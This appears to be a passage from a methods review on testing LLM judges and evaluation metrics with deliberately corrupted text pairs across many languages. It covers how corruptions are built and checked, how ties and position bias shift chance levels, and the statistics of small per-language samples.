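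| Hebrew | Highly fusional | −0.31 | −0.23 |

Mondshine and colleagues conclude that overlap metrics work poorly for fusional languages, but their evidence for this as a general rule is weak. They report that ROUGE-1 correlates at −0.25 with coherence and −0.20 with completeness in the highly fusional group, but the negative values come from Hebrew. In Arabic, the correlations are positive and about the same as in Chinese.

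Pooling languages also distorts the group figures. For chrF, a metric that compares short runs of letters, the correlation with coherence was −0.21 in Hebrew and 0.09 in Arabic, but −0.46 when the two were combined. A pooled correlation can fall outside the range of the separate correlations when the languages have different average scores, and coherence ratings averaged 3.8 for Hebrew summaries and 2.6 for Arabic ones.

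The Hebrew result seems related to how words are built. Hebrew attaches words such as "and", "the" and "in" to the next word, so the same noun can appear as a different word in the summary and the reference. When the researchers split words into smaller pieces before calculating ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence, its correlation with coherence in Hebrew rose from −0.26 to 0.46. COMET, which doesn't depend on exact matches, had a correlation of 0.35 with coherence in the highly fusional group. The correlation was only 0.05 for Gemini 1.0 Pro as a judge, though that model is now very old.

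The study gives only indirect evidence that the corruption made the summaries worse. In every language, the two models' summaries of the same article differed by about one point on average, and Mondshine and colleagues attribute this gap to the corruption. They don't report how people rated a summary before and after corruption, or how large the gap was in the earlier, uncorrupted data.

### Damage written by a person or a model

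Rules are poor at producing plausible false facts, so some researchers ask a person to write them. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* started with 106 highly rated Korean answers and excluded 18 that were unsuitable, such as answers to requests for imaginary stories. An annotator added false information to the other 88 by changing single words, whole sentences or the argument of a paragraph, and marked and explained each change. Three reviewers then judged whether the marked passages were true.

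Only 54 of the 88 pairs passed review. The reviewers failed to identify the error in the other 34 (39%), even though a person had deliberately written each one. Some of those errors may have been real but obscure. Discarding them makes the remaining pairs more trustworthy but also easier, because the test keeps only errors that all three reviewers recognised.

A language model can write damage much faster. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had Gemini 3 Flash corrupt answers by OpenAI's o3 model in four ways:

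- It swapped cause and effect, so that raising interest rates caused inflation instead of the reverse.
- It left out a crucial detail. In one example, a command to delete inactive users from a database lost its condition and would have deleted every user.
- It replaced a name, number or other key item with a related but wrong one.
- It reversed a logical condition, so that only people who were not administrators could install a program.

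The model was prompted to make minimal changes and log them, which makes the result much easier to check. Two annotators checked 96 of the corrupted answers. Of the 64 that answered difficult questions, mostly in programming and mathematics, they confirmed that 59 (92.2%) were now wrong. Two were borderline, one was not wrong, and two were outside the annotators' expertise. With a sample of 64, the true rate is plausibly between about 83% and 97%.

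The other 32 were pieces of creative writing, and the annotators confirmed only 19 of them (59.4%), probably because a story has no facts to get wrong. A story may be just as good if its hero takes a train to Lyon instead of Paris. If the 13 unconfirmed pieces were neither better nor worse than the originals, a perfect judge forced to choose would pick the original in only about 80% of the pairs. The researchers left creative writing out of their main results.

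These figures are for English and a recent model. A model may do much worse in a language in which it is less proficient. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that judges with limited proficiency in a low-resource language can misjudge the quality of outputs. A model with the same weakness may also fail to damage a text as instructed, or may add unrequested errors.

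The model may do little damage to the text, or even improve it. Deviyani and Diaz asked Llama-3-8B to make outputs slightly worse. In their English example, it rewrote the sentence about the cake as "John mentioned he didn't enjoy the cake she made", which is a harmless paraphrase. In a German example, it misspelled "prämierten" ("award-winning") as "premierten" and replaced one preposition with another that fits just as well, so the spelling mistake is the only damage. If the original is clumsy, as machine output in a low-resource language often is, a model's rewrite may well be smoother.

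### Checking that the damage worked

The most direct way to check that a corrupted version is really worse is to ask native speakers. They should see the two versions in random order, without labels, and say which is worse or whether there is no real difference. If they know which version is corrupted, they may find fault with a harmless change. To judge changes of fact, they also need the source text. A small sample helps, but it can't rule out occasional pairs where the corrupted version isn't worse. If reviewers confirm all 30 pairs in a random sample, the failure rate among the rest could still be nearly 10%.

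Native speakers can confirm that a corrupted text is worse, but not why an evaluator rated the original higher. The lower rating may be due to the damage, or just to the text having been edited. Sham edits, which change the surface of a text without lowering its quality, can help separate these two explanations, much as a placebo does in a drug trial.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, used this control in a benchmark of research proposals written by language models. Each proposal had six parts, including a hypothesis, the measurement that would decide it and the result that would prove it wrong. For 20 cases, the researchers made subtle corruptions of three qualities: how well the proposal drew on the literature, whether its measurement was decisive, and whether it could be proved wrong. Every corruption had a matching sham edit, a rewrite of the same part in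 the same style with its content intact. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the original with each of the two edited versions, in both orders, and could declare a tie. The researchers then calculated an adjusted preference:

> adjusted preference = P(original wins against corrupted version) − P(original wins against sham edit)

Here P is the share of comparisons that the original wins. Suppose a judge prefers the original to the corrupted version in 80% of comparisons and to the sham edit in 30%. Its adjusted preference is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Without the control, the 80% would overstate how sensitive the judge is to damage.

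In the actual study, the judge declared a tie in all 40 sham-edit comparisons for each quality, so there was nothing to subtract. The adjusted preference was 0.550 for use of the literature, 0.775 for the decisive measurement and 0.537 for whether the proposal could be proved wrong. Overall it was 0.621 (95% confidence interval 0.567 to 0.679). When the researchers used obvious defects instead, the judge preferred the original every time, so a test with only obvious defects would not have revealed its trouble with subtler ones.

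The subtle corruptions were hard to make. Eight of the 20 cases needed replacement texts because the first attempts didn't seem natural, and two validators agreed in only 65.6% of their judgments about which quality a corruption had harmed. Wang and colleagues therefore claim only that the judge was sensitive to these defects in these 20 cases.

The adjusted preference also depends on how often an evaluator declares ties. A judge that detects all the damage and calls every sham edit a tie can reach 1. A metric that gives each text a precise score will almost never produce a tie, so even if sham edits don't systematically raise or lower its scores, it will score the original higher in about half of those comparisons. If it detects all the damage, its adjusted preference will still be only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Adjusted preferences therefore can't be compared between judges that use ties and metrics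 that almost never produce them.

Sham edits can be simple. In their test of dates, Amrhein and colleagues changed "November" to "Nov." in the good translation and to "August" in the bad one. Both versions contain an edit, so an evaluator can't succeed just by scoring unedited text higher. The same method works in any language that abbreviates month names. If no suitable rule is available, a native speaker can write a few dozen sham edits by hand.

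### A checklist for building the pairs

- Use originals that native speakers wrote or rated highly. To compare languages, use texts with the same content in each.
- For changes of fact, make sure the evaluator has the source, a reference or the knowledge it needs.
- Before running a rule on the whole dataset, try it on ten or so sentences and ask a speaker of the language whether it does any harm.
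- Use several types of damage, keep them the same in every language, and report accuracy for each type separately.
- Remove pairs in which the two versions are identical, and treat capitals, spacing and punctuation the same way in both.
- Have native speakers compare a random sample of pairs without labels, and publish the share they confirm for each language and kind of text.
- Include sham edits and report how often the evaluator prefers the original to them.

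## Scoring the pairs and finding the chance level

An evaluator that prefers the original in only 40% of pairs may still be no worse than guessing. Suppose it gives every text a random whole number from 1 to 5. Two such numbers are equal one time in five, so it ties on 20% of pairs. In the other 80% it is equally likely to favour either version, so the original wins in 40%. If ties count as failures, this evaluator's chance level is 40%. For an evaluator that ties on a share t of pairs, it is:

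> chance level = (1 − t) / 2

The chance level can be much lower than 50%, because many judges give most texts the same score. If a judge gives a score of 4 to 80% of texts and 5 to the rest, whatever their quality, it ties on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²) and scores the original higher in half of the others, so its chance level is 16%. An evaluator is below chance only if it scores the corrupted version higher more often than it scores the original higher, so with enough ties, an accuracy far below 50% can be above chance.

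### Four ways to count a tie

Let W be the number of pairs in which the original wins, L the number in which it loses, T the number of ties and N the total.

| Ties count as | Accuracy | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (strict accuracy) | W / N | (1 − t) / 2 |
| Half a success (half-credit accuracy) | (W + T/2) / N | 50% |
| Nothing (dropped) | W / (W + L) | 50% |
| Successes | (W + T) / N | (1 + t) / 2 |

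Deviyani and Diaz's formula gives strict accuracy. ROUGE-1's score of 0% on swapped words therefore comes entirely from ties.

Half credit gives the same result, on average, as breaking each tie with a coin toss. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) similarly scores a judge's agreement with people as 1 for a match, ½ for a tie against a decisive verdict and 0 for a reversal. Half-credit accuracy also keeps its link with Kendall's coefficient when there are ties. Doubling the accuracy and subtracting 1 gives (W − L) / N, which is negative exactly when losses outnumber wins.

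Dropping ties also puts the chance level at 50%, but it rewards an evaluator for tying on hard pairs. An evaluator with two wins, no losses and 198 ties would score 100%. Deutsch and colleagues found a similar problem in translation research. Some versions of Kendall's coefficient are undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and researchers usually leave such sentences out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded a metric's scores into a few wide bands, so that it gave every translation of many difficult sentences the same score, and its average correlation rose sharply.

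Counting ties as successes makes sense only when measuring how often an evaluator avoids preferring the damaged text. Under this rule, an evaluator that gives every text the same score gets 100%.

Deutsch and colleagues' results show how much the rule for ties matters. One older version of Kendall's coefficient ignores pairs that people rated equal and counts a metric's ties as errors, so it equals twice the strict accuracy minus 1. MaTESe, a metric that tied on 72% of English–German pairs, scored −0.459, which corresponds to a strict accuracy of 27%. Breaking its ties at random raised the coefficient to about 0.15, or an accuracy of roughly 58%, even though this added no information about translation quality. COMET-22, which tied on only 1.3% of pairs, gained about 0.005.

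### Two languages with 200 pairs each

Suppose a judge scores 200 pairs in each of two languages. In language A the original wins 70 times, loses 50 times and ties 80 times. In language B it wins 40 times, loses 72 times and ties 88 times.

| Ties count as | Language A | Chance level in A | Language B | Chance level in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 35% | 30% | 20% | 28% |
| Half a success | 55% | 50% | 42% | 50% |
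| Nothing (dropped) | 58% | 50% | 36% | 50% |
| Successes | 75% | 70% | 64% | 72% |

The judge favours the original in A and the corrupted version in B, but only a comparison with the right chance level shows this. If ties count as failures, both languages score below 50%, and a careless reader might conclude that the judge is inverted in both. If ties count as successes, both score above 50%, and the judge seems to pass.

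A sign test can check whether either result might be luck. It ignores ties and asks how surprising the split between wins and losses would be if each were equally likely:

> z = (W − L) / √(W + L)

Values of z beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. For language A, z is 20/√120, or about 1.8, so the judge's slight preference for the original could be due to chance. For language B, z is −32/√112, or about −3.0, which is good evidence of an inversion, provided the corrupted versions really are worse.

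Testing strict accuracy against 50% would give a very different answer for A. The original won 70 times, compared with the 100 expected from a coin toss, so z would be −4.2. This would appear to be overwhelming evidence of an inversion, even though the judge preferred the original more often than the corrupted output in that language.

### How close two scores must be to count as a tie

Metrics with decimal scores almost never produce ties, so strict accuracy unfairly favors them over judges that use a five-point scale. Deutsch and colleagues faced the opposite problem in translation, where their measure gave credit for correctly predicted ties and so put metrics with decimal scores at a disadvantage.

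Tie calibration treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. A program tries every gap that occurs in the data as the threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy against the human ratings. For COMET-22 in English–German, the threshold was 0.11. The choice of measure changed the metrics' ranking a lot. MaTESe ranked second of 18 by one version of Kendall's coefficient, 16th by another and fourth by accuracy after tie calibration.

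The best threshold for one dataset may not suit another. In Chinese–English, a threshold chosen on the 2021 data worked poorly on the 2022 data, and vice versa. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this is because people rated 23% of pairs equal in 2021 and 41% in 2022. Thresholds can also produce inconsistent results. If scores less than 1.5 points apart count as tied, a score of 1 ties with 2 and 2 ties with 3, but 1 does not tie with 3.

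Tie calibration does not suit corrupted pairs, because a tie is never the right answer. If ties count as failures, a larger threshold can only lower accuracy. If they count as successes, a large enough threshold gives any evaluator 100%. If they get half credit, a large enough threshold would turn all of an inverted evaluator's verdicts into ties and raise its score to 50%, hiding the inversion. A team that wants to ignore tiny gaps should choose a threshold before looking at the results, or report several. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark on recreating scientific figures, compares thresholds of 0, 2 and 5 points. Agreement between the judge and people stayed between 50.9% and 52.6%.

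### Judges that choose between two outputs

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the text in one position, such as the first. If the original always comes first, a judge that always answers "A" scores 100%. If the original always comes second, the same judge scores 0% and appears to prefer the corrupted text every time.

In an early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for judges, the correct answer always came first, and most judges got a perfect score because of this order. The benchmark now presents every pair in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" gets 50%.

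The direction of position bias can depend on the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked judges to compare similar summaries of news articles, showing each pair in both orders. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary both times for 52% of pairs. When the article came after them, this fell to 7%, and the model more often chose the second summary. A measurement of position bias from one prompt therefore may not apply to another.

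Once a judge has seen a pair in both orders, there are several ways to combine the two verdicts:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Average of the two | Right, with a tie allowed | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original, tie | ¾ | 1 | 0 |
| Original, corrupted | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Tie, tie | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, tie | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

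Averaging the verdicts puts the chance level at 50%, whatever the position bias. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses the strictest rule, "consistent accuracy", which counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that tosses a coin each time gets 25% of pairs correct under this rule. A judge that ignores the texts and picks the first position 90% of the time gets 9% correct (0.9 × 0.1), and one that always picks the first position gets none.

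In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used the middle rule on 350 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions. They compared all their judges with a "random guessing baseline of 50%", and most of the judges fine-tuned for judging scored below it. But for a judge that never declares a tie, the middle rule is the same as the strictest one, so coin tosses would score 25%. Prometheus2-7b, which had no tie option, scored 35%, and its verdicts were inconsistent on 52% of pairs. If none of those inconsistent pairs were counted as correct, it was consistently wrong on at most 13%, so it was above chance.

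Tan and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B with two prompts. With one, it chose the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts and scored 7.4%. With the other, it declared a tie in 618 of 700 and scored 6.6%. In both cases it mostly failed to choose between the answers based on their content, so neither score suggests that it preferred wrong answers.

The chance level depends on the judge and can be anywhere from 0% to 50%, so 25% is not right for every judge. For example, a judge that always picks the longer text gives the same verdict in both orders. If half the corruptions lengthen the text and half shorten it, this judge is right on half the pairs. Its consistent accuracy is then 50%, even though its verdicts don't depend on quality.

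It is safer to treat the two orders as one trial. The trial is a win if the judge picks the original both times, a loss if it picks the corrupted version both times, and a tie otherwise. The sign test then works as before. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) similarly point out that when texts are ranked with both orders counting equally, a reversed verdict amounts to a tie. They found that reversals were most common when two texts were close in quality, so we should expect many in a test that uses subtle damage.

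The share of reversals can also help identify position bias. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), random noise alone can reverse at most half of a judge's verdicts. If a judge picks its preferred text with probability p, the chance of a reversal is 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. A judge that ignores the texts and picks the first position with probability q reverses its verdict with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50%. If q is 88%, for example, the reversal rate is 79%. In that study 55.4% of all pairs had reversed verdicts, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 still reversed 11.7% to 20.0% of their preferences in *CodeHOI* (2026), where judges compared computer-generated 3D scenes.

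Keeping only the pairs with consistent verdicts can be misleading for the same reason as dropping ties. *Who Judges Matters* measured how much judges favour outputs from their own model family. The estimate roughly tripled when it covered only consistent pairs, partly because some judges had many more such pairs than others.

A judge can have high order consistency without being good at choosing, especially if it can declare ties. The consistency expected by chance depends on how often the judge uses each verdict (*mimeo*, 2026). A judge that randomly declares a tie 80% of the time, and otherwise picks either text with equal probability, agrees with itself on 66% of pairs (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²).

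Zarei and colleagues made their judges more consistent by offering an "Equal" option and asking for a written analysis of each summary before the verdict. But the judges then declared a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons, and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. If these had been corrupted pairs, consistent accuracy could have been at most 29%.

### Measuring what a judge does when there is no difference

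The formulas above assume that a judge who can't detect the damage is equally likely to prefer either version. A team can check this by giving the judge pairs with no difference in quality.

Sham edits are a better control than identical texts, because their wording differs from the original's. Any preference between identical texts must come from position or noise, but a judge's results on them can give the wrong impression. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, non-empty texts. It never declared a tie on 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same list of requirements, and in 58 of them it chose the same position in both orders. A team that tested only identical texts would have wrongly concluded that this judge declares a tie when two answers are equally good.

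The wording of the prompt can also change the tie rate. With a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer in 94% of verdicts when that answer met just one more requirement than the other. With a stricter prompt, this fell to 50% because the judge declared more ties. Random guessing without ties would give the same strict accuracy, but it would choose the worse answer half the time.

### Evaluators that label each text good or bad

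Some evaluators label each text 1 for good or 0 for bad. You can calculate their half-credit accuracy without knowing which original each corrupted version came from.

In each pair, let a be the original's label and b the corrupted version's. The half-credit score is (1 + a − b)/2, which is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. Averaging over all pairs gives:

> half-credit accuracy = (1 + share of originals labelled good − share of corrupted versions labelled good) / 2

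Sensitivity is the share of originals labelled good, and specificity is the share of corrupted versions labelled bad. Half-credit accuracy is the average of the two, which statisticians call balanced accuracy. Suppose an evaluator labels 12 of 20 originals and 15 of their 20 corrupted versions as good. Sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 25%, so half-credit accuracy is 42.5%. Strict accuracy, unlike half-credit accuracy, depends on how the labels are paired. Only five corrupted versions are labelled bad, so there can be at most five wins, and strict accuracy could be anything from 0% to 25%.

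Studies with such labels often report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the labels match the correct ones, from −1 to 1. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, a paper on predicting the effects of chemicals, show how to write it in terms of sensitivity and specificity. With equal numbers of originals and corrupted versions, and a share p of all texts labelled good, it is:

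> Matthews correlation = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

If the denominator is positive, the coefficient is negative exactly when half-credit accuracy is below 50%. If the evaluator gives every text the same label, the denominator is zero, so the coefficient is undefined, but half-credit accuracy is still 50%.

Pokharel and Agrawal report a coefficient of −0.23 for one fine-tuned version of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, on original and word-shuffled passages. The coefficient's denominator is never more than 1, so if they calculated this figure over all the passages together, half-credit accuracy was at least 38.5% but below the chance level of 50%. The gap is at most 11.5 percentage points, which is smaller than a coefficient of −0.23 might suggest.

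### How many pairs each language needs

Pokharel and Agrawal used 20 originals and 20 corrupted versions in each of 115 languages. With 20 pairs and no ties, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 50% is about plus or minus 22 percentage points, so a test of this size can't distinguish a fairly good evaluator from one that guesses.

If an evaluator decided every pair by coin toss, it would have a 5.8% chance of getting six or fewer right out of 20. Across 115 languages, it would score 30% or less in about six or seven, and there would be a roughly 50% chance that it scored 20% or less in at least one. Someone looking only at the worst languages could easily mistake these chance results for "inversions".

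The usual formula for a 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n the number of pairs. It relies on a normal approximation that works badly in small samples. If an evaluator gets all 20 pairs right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true accuracy were certain to be 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that even with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both available in standard software. For 20 right out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

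With 200 pairs, the margin around 50% shrinks to about 7 points. A team needs about 194 decided pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 40% at the usual 5% significance level. If the judge ties as often as it did in language B, the team needs nearly 350 pairs in total.

Ties make the interval for half-credit accuracy somewhat narrower, because a score of ½ is closer to the average than 0 or 1 is. In language B, the 95% interval around 42% runs from about 37% to 47%. In language A, the interval around 55% runs from just under 50% to 60%, which agrees with the sign test.

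These calculations treat every pair as independent. If a team damages each of 50 originals in four ways, it has 200 pairs, but an evaluator that misreads one original may fail on all four pairs made from it. With a correlation of 0.5 between pairs that share an original, the 200 pairs carry only as much information as 80 independent ones. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, standard errors that allow for such grouping can be more than three times as large as those usually reported.

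The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole originals. A program draws 50 originals at random from the 50, allowing repeats, keeps all four pairs for each one drawn, and recalculates the accuracy. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach for several paraphrases of one question. The bootstrap works with any tie rule, but Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were also too narrow in small samples. Showing a pair in both orders, or asking the judge again, doesn't add an independent pair either.

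### Comparing many languages

Accuracy would vary across languages even if the evaluator were equally good in all of them, because each language has a limited number of pairs. To estimate the real variation, subtract the part due to sampling:

> real variance ≈ variance of the measured accuracies − average sampling variance

Suppose accuracy averages 60% across many languages, with a standard deviation of 14 points and 20 pairs per language. The variance is 14², or 196. Sampling alone would produce a variance of about 60 × 40 / 20 = 120. Subtracting this leaves 76, so the standard deviation of true accuracy across languages is about 9 points. If the subtraction gives zero or a negative number, the data provide no evidence that the languages differ.

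Only 76/196, or 39%, of the measured variance comes from true differences between languages, so an extreme score probably exaggerates how far a language is from the average. If a language scored 30%, which is 30 points below the average, a better estimate of its true accuracy would be about 12 points below, or 48%. This assumes that true accuracies are roughly normally distributed. If a few languages were truly exceptional, their estimates would be too close to the average.

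Wei and Jia separated sampling effects from real errors in a similar way when they compared metrics with human ratings. BERTScore, a metric that compares texts using a language model's representations of their words, chose the wrong translation system in 10.2% of comparisons. They attributed 8.6 percentage points of this to the metric's bias, 1.3 to the limited number of translations and 0.3 to noise in the human ratings. Sampling mattered little there because they had over a thousand translations from each system. With 20 pairs per language, sampling can account for most of the differences.

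When every language has the same passages, evaluator results should be compared passage by passage. Suppose an evaluator gets 170 of 200 pairs right in French and 152 in Telugu, with 30 passages right only in French and 12 right only in Telugu. Applying the sign test to those 42 passages, which is known as McNemar's test, gives a z of 2.8. Treating the two sets of passages as unrelated gives only 2.3.

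Testing many languages also creates false alarms. If a team ran 100 tests at the 5% level and no language had a real effect, about five would be significant anyway. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 115 languages, each p-value would have to be below 0.0004. Language B's p-value is about 0.003, so it would count as an inversion in a study of one or two languages but not in one of 115. With only 20 pairs and no ties, a language would need two or fewer correct pairs to meet the stricter threshold.

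Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and detects slightly more real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Usami and colleagues used it for four tests of whether judges preferred one of two identical texts less than 5% of the time. In each test, the judges showed no preference in any of 102 pairs, which gave a p-value of about 0.005, or 0.021 after correction.

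A team with 115 languages may find these corrections too strict. It could use a small test to pick out suspicious languages, then test those again with a few hundred new pairs. It should analyze the new results separately, because adding them to the old ones would bring back the bad luck that made some of the languages look suspicious.

### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the number of wins, losses and ties in each language, since anyone can then apply a different tie rule. For language B, an entry might read:

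> The judge preferred the original in 40 of 200 pairs and the corrupted version in 72, and tied on 88. With half credit for ties, its accuracy was 42% (95% interval 37% to 47%), against a chance level of 50%.

For a judge that compares two texts in both orders, the counts should show how often it chose the original twice, chose the corrupted version twice, reversed its verdict, or declared a tie at least once. Answers a program can't read need a separate count, because treating them as ties or failures could hide a fault in the prompt or software. Usami and colleagues excluded one judge because more than 1% of its outputs were invalid, although it had chosen the right answer 98% of the time.

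Readers also need to know how many different originals the pairs came from, what threshold the team used for ties, how often the evaluator preferred originals to sham edits, and how many languages the team tested, including those with no unusual results.

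## What the tests have found, language by language

Five studies from 2024 to 2026 report how well evaluators tell good texts from damaged or wrong ones, by language or language group. Most evaluators did worse in low-resource languages, but their scores usually fell toward chance, not below it. The clearest case of below-chance scoring on damaged text came from one fine-tuned model, and the effect was much stronger in high-resource languages.

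### An inversion in high-resource languages

Pokharel and Agrawal tested two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse, on word-shuffled passages in 115 languages. The models labelled each passage separately, as 1 for high quality or 0 for low quality, so there were no pairs to compare and no ties to score. The study reports Matthews correlations, for which chance is 0, corresponding to a half-credit accuracy of 50%.

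The researchers tested each model as released, in a version fine-tuned on 20 labelled passages per language, and in a version trained by direct preference optimisation. This method shows the model a right and a wrong rating for the same passage and makes the right one more likely. All the test passages were new to the models.

Using Joshi and colleagues' classes, the study counted 61 languages as low-resource (classes 0 to 2) and 43 as high-resource (classes 3 to 5). The Matthews correlations were:

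| Model | Low-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, as released | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on labels | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1, preference-trained | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Aya Expanse, as released | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Aya Expanse, fine-tuned on labels | −0.06 | −0.43 |
| Aya Expanse, preference-trained | 0.07 | 0.50 |

As released, both models did only a little better than guessing in low-resource languages. If the researchers calculated each coefficient over all the passages in a group, a coefficient of 0.12 means a half-credit accuracy of at most 56%.

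By the same calculation, the version of Aya fine-tuned on labels did worse than guessing in high-resource languages, with half-credit accuracy below 50% and possibly as low as 28.5%. Luck can't explain this result, because that group has 1,720 passages. In low-resource languages, its accuracy was at least 47%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Two other measures support this reading. One is the F1 score, which here appears to be an average over the two labels. If so, a model that gave every passage the same label, whatever the text, would score 0.33. The fine-tuned Aya averaged only 0.28 in high-resource languages.

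The other measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, describes how much the labels for originals differ from the labels for corrupted passages, regardless of which get the better labels. It was 0.10 for the fine-tuned Aya and 0.04 for Aya as released. Fine-tuning increased the difference between the two sets of labels, but the fine-tuned model gave the better labels to the corrupted passages.

Pokharel and Agrawal call this "stark underperformance" and present it as an argument for preference training. That training helped Aya a lot in high-resource languages, but Aya's coefficient in low-resource languages fell from 0.12 to 0.07. The preference-trained Aya averaged F1 scores of about 0.5 in each of classes 0, 1 and 2, 0.69 in class 3, and 0.82 in classes 4 and 5. Counting class 3 as low-resource would have raised both groups' averages and left the gap between them about the same.

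### Evaluators that barely distinguish good from bad

In at least 20 languages, including Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Zulu and Sinhala, the preference-trained Aya had an F1 score of exactly 0.33, most likely because it gave all 40 passages the same label. Every pair would then be a tie, so half-credit accuracy would be 50% and strict accuracy 0%. In English, the same model scored 0.97, so it labelled about 39 of the 40 passages correctly.

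Scores on a finer scale show a similar loss of sensitivity. In *MM-EVAL*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators 50 reading-comprehension tests in each of 122 languages. A good test had a passage, a question about it and suitable answer choices. For the bad version, the researchers combined a passage, a question and answers from different tests, using the same combinations in every language so that only the language varied.

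For this part, the study reports average scores rather than pairwise accuracy. For GPT-4, the open judge Prometheus2-8x7B and the reward model Skywork, the gap between the scores of good and bad tests tended to shrink in languages with fewer resources. The study used the same Common Crawl cut-offs as Lai and colleagues, but counted everything below 0.1% as low-resource. Earlier research had found that LLM judges often score texts in low-resource languages too generously. Son and colleagues saw this with the bad tests, but the good ones received lower scores than in other languages. The two averages therefore moved closer together, which is different from bad tests scoring higher than good ones.

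To compare evaluators, they calculated a consistency index:

> index = average over languages of (score gap in the language ÷ largest score gap in any language)

An evaluator with the same gap in every language has an index of 1. The proprietary judges scored about 0.8 or higher, while the open judges and reward models generally did not exceed 0.6. The index can hide a language in which the evaluator prefers the corrupted outputs. If the gaps in three languages were 4, 4 and −1 points, the index would be 0.58, despite the inversion in the third.

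Individual verdicts sometimes reversed between languages. Prometheus2-8x7B gave a good test about early humans 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where its explanation described a question about a device's battery life. It gave a jumbled test 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, where it praised the passage for supporting the question. These two examples show that a judge can confidently score a text it has badly misread, but not how often verdicts reversed.

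### Foreign words in an otherwise good answer

Another part of the same benchmark uses corrupted pairs of the usual kind. GPT-4o inserted words from other languages into good answers, and Son and colleagues checked that the results were convincing. For example, it added phrases such as "urban green spaces" and "mental health" to a Basque answer about city parks. This part has 97 to 194 pairs in each of seven languages: Arabic, Basque, Bengali, Catalan, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese.

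The researchers tested 12 evaluators, which gives 84 combinations of evaluator and language. Only two scored below chance (50%), both from GPT-3.5-Turbo: 49.5% in Vietnamese and 49.0% in Catalan. Each is one pair short of 50%, so neither is evidence of an inversion. The Catalan figure corresponds to 47.5 pairs out of 97, which shows that ties counted as half a success.

Basque was the only low-resource language of the seven. The results there ranged widely:

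| Evaluator | Basque | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork (reward model) | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4 | 77.1% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 74.5% |
| Prometheus2-8x7B | 60.2% | 84.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.7% | 53.9% |
| Tulu 2.5 (reward model) | 54.2% | 77.6% |

Four of these six evaluators did worse in Basque than in Spanish, some by more than 20 points. Skywork and GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly better in Basque, but with 166 and 192 pairs the differences could easily be luck. GPT-4o did much worse than Skywork even though GPT-4o had written the foreign words into the answers.

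### How far scores fall after an edit

Chang and colleagues measured how much scores changed instead of counting which version won. They edited news headlines and summaries in English, French, German, Bengali, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu, and treated the last four as low-resource. Each task had six kinds of edit, with 200 pairs for each kind in each language. The judges scored each text separately on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the average drop from the original to the edited version.

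An evaluator that can't detect the edits should have an average score drop of about 0. But a positive average drop doesn't guarantee an accuracy above 50%. Suppose an evaluator scores one corrupted text 4 points below its original and three others 1 point above theirs. The average drop is 0.25, but the evaluator ranks only one pair in four correctly. The study doesn't report accuracy, which can't be calculated from the averages.

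The results by language cover eight of the ten judges. On average across the six edits, the original texts scored higher than the edited ones in all 112 combinations of judge, task and language. The smallest gap was 0.018 points, for Qwen-turbo on Urdu summaries. The gap was 0.022 for GLM-4-9B on Telugu summaries and 0.025 for Qwen-turbo on Hindi ones. In these three cases, the judges barely reacted to the edits.

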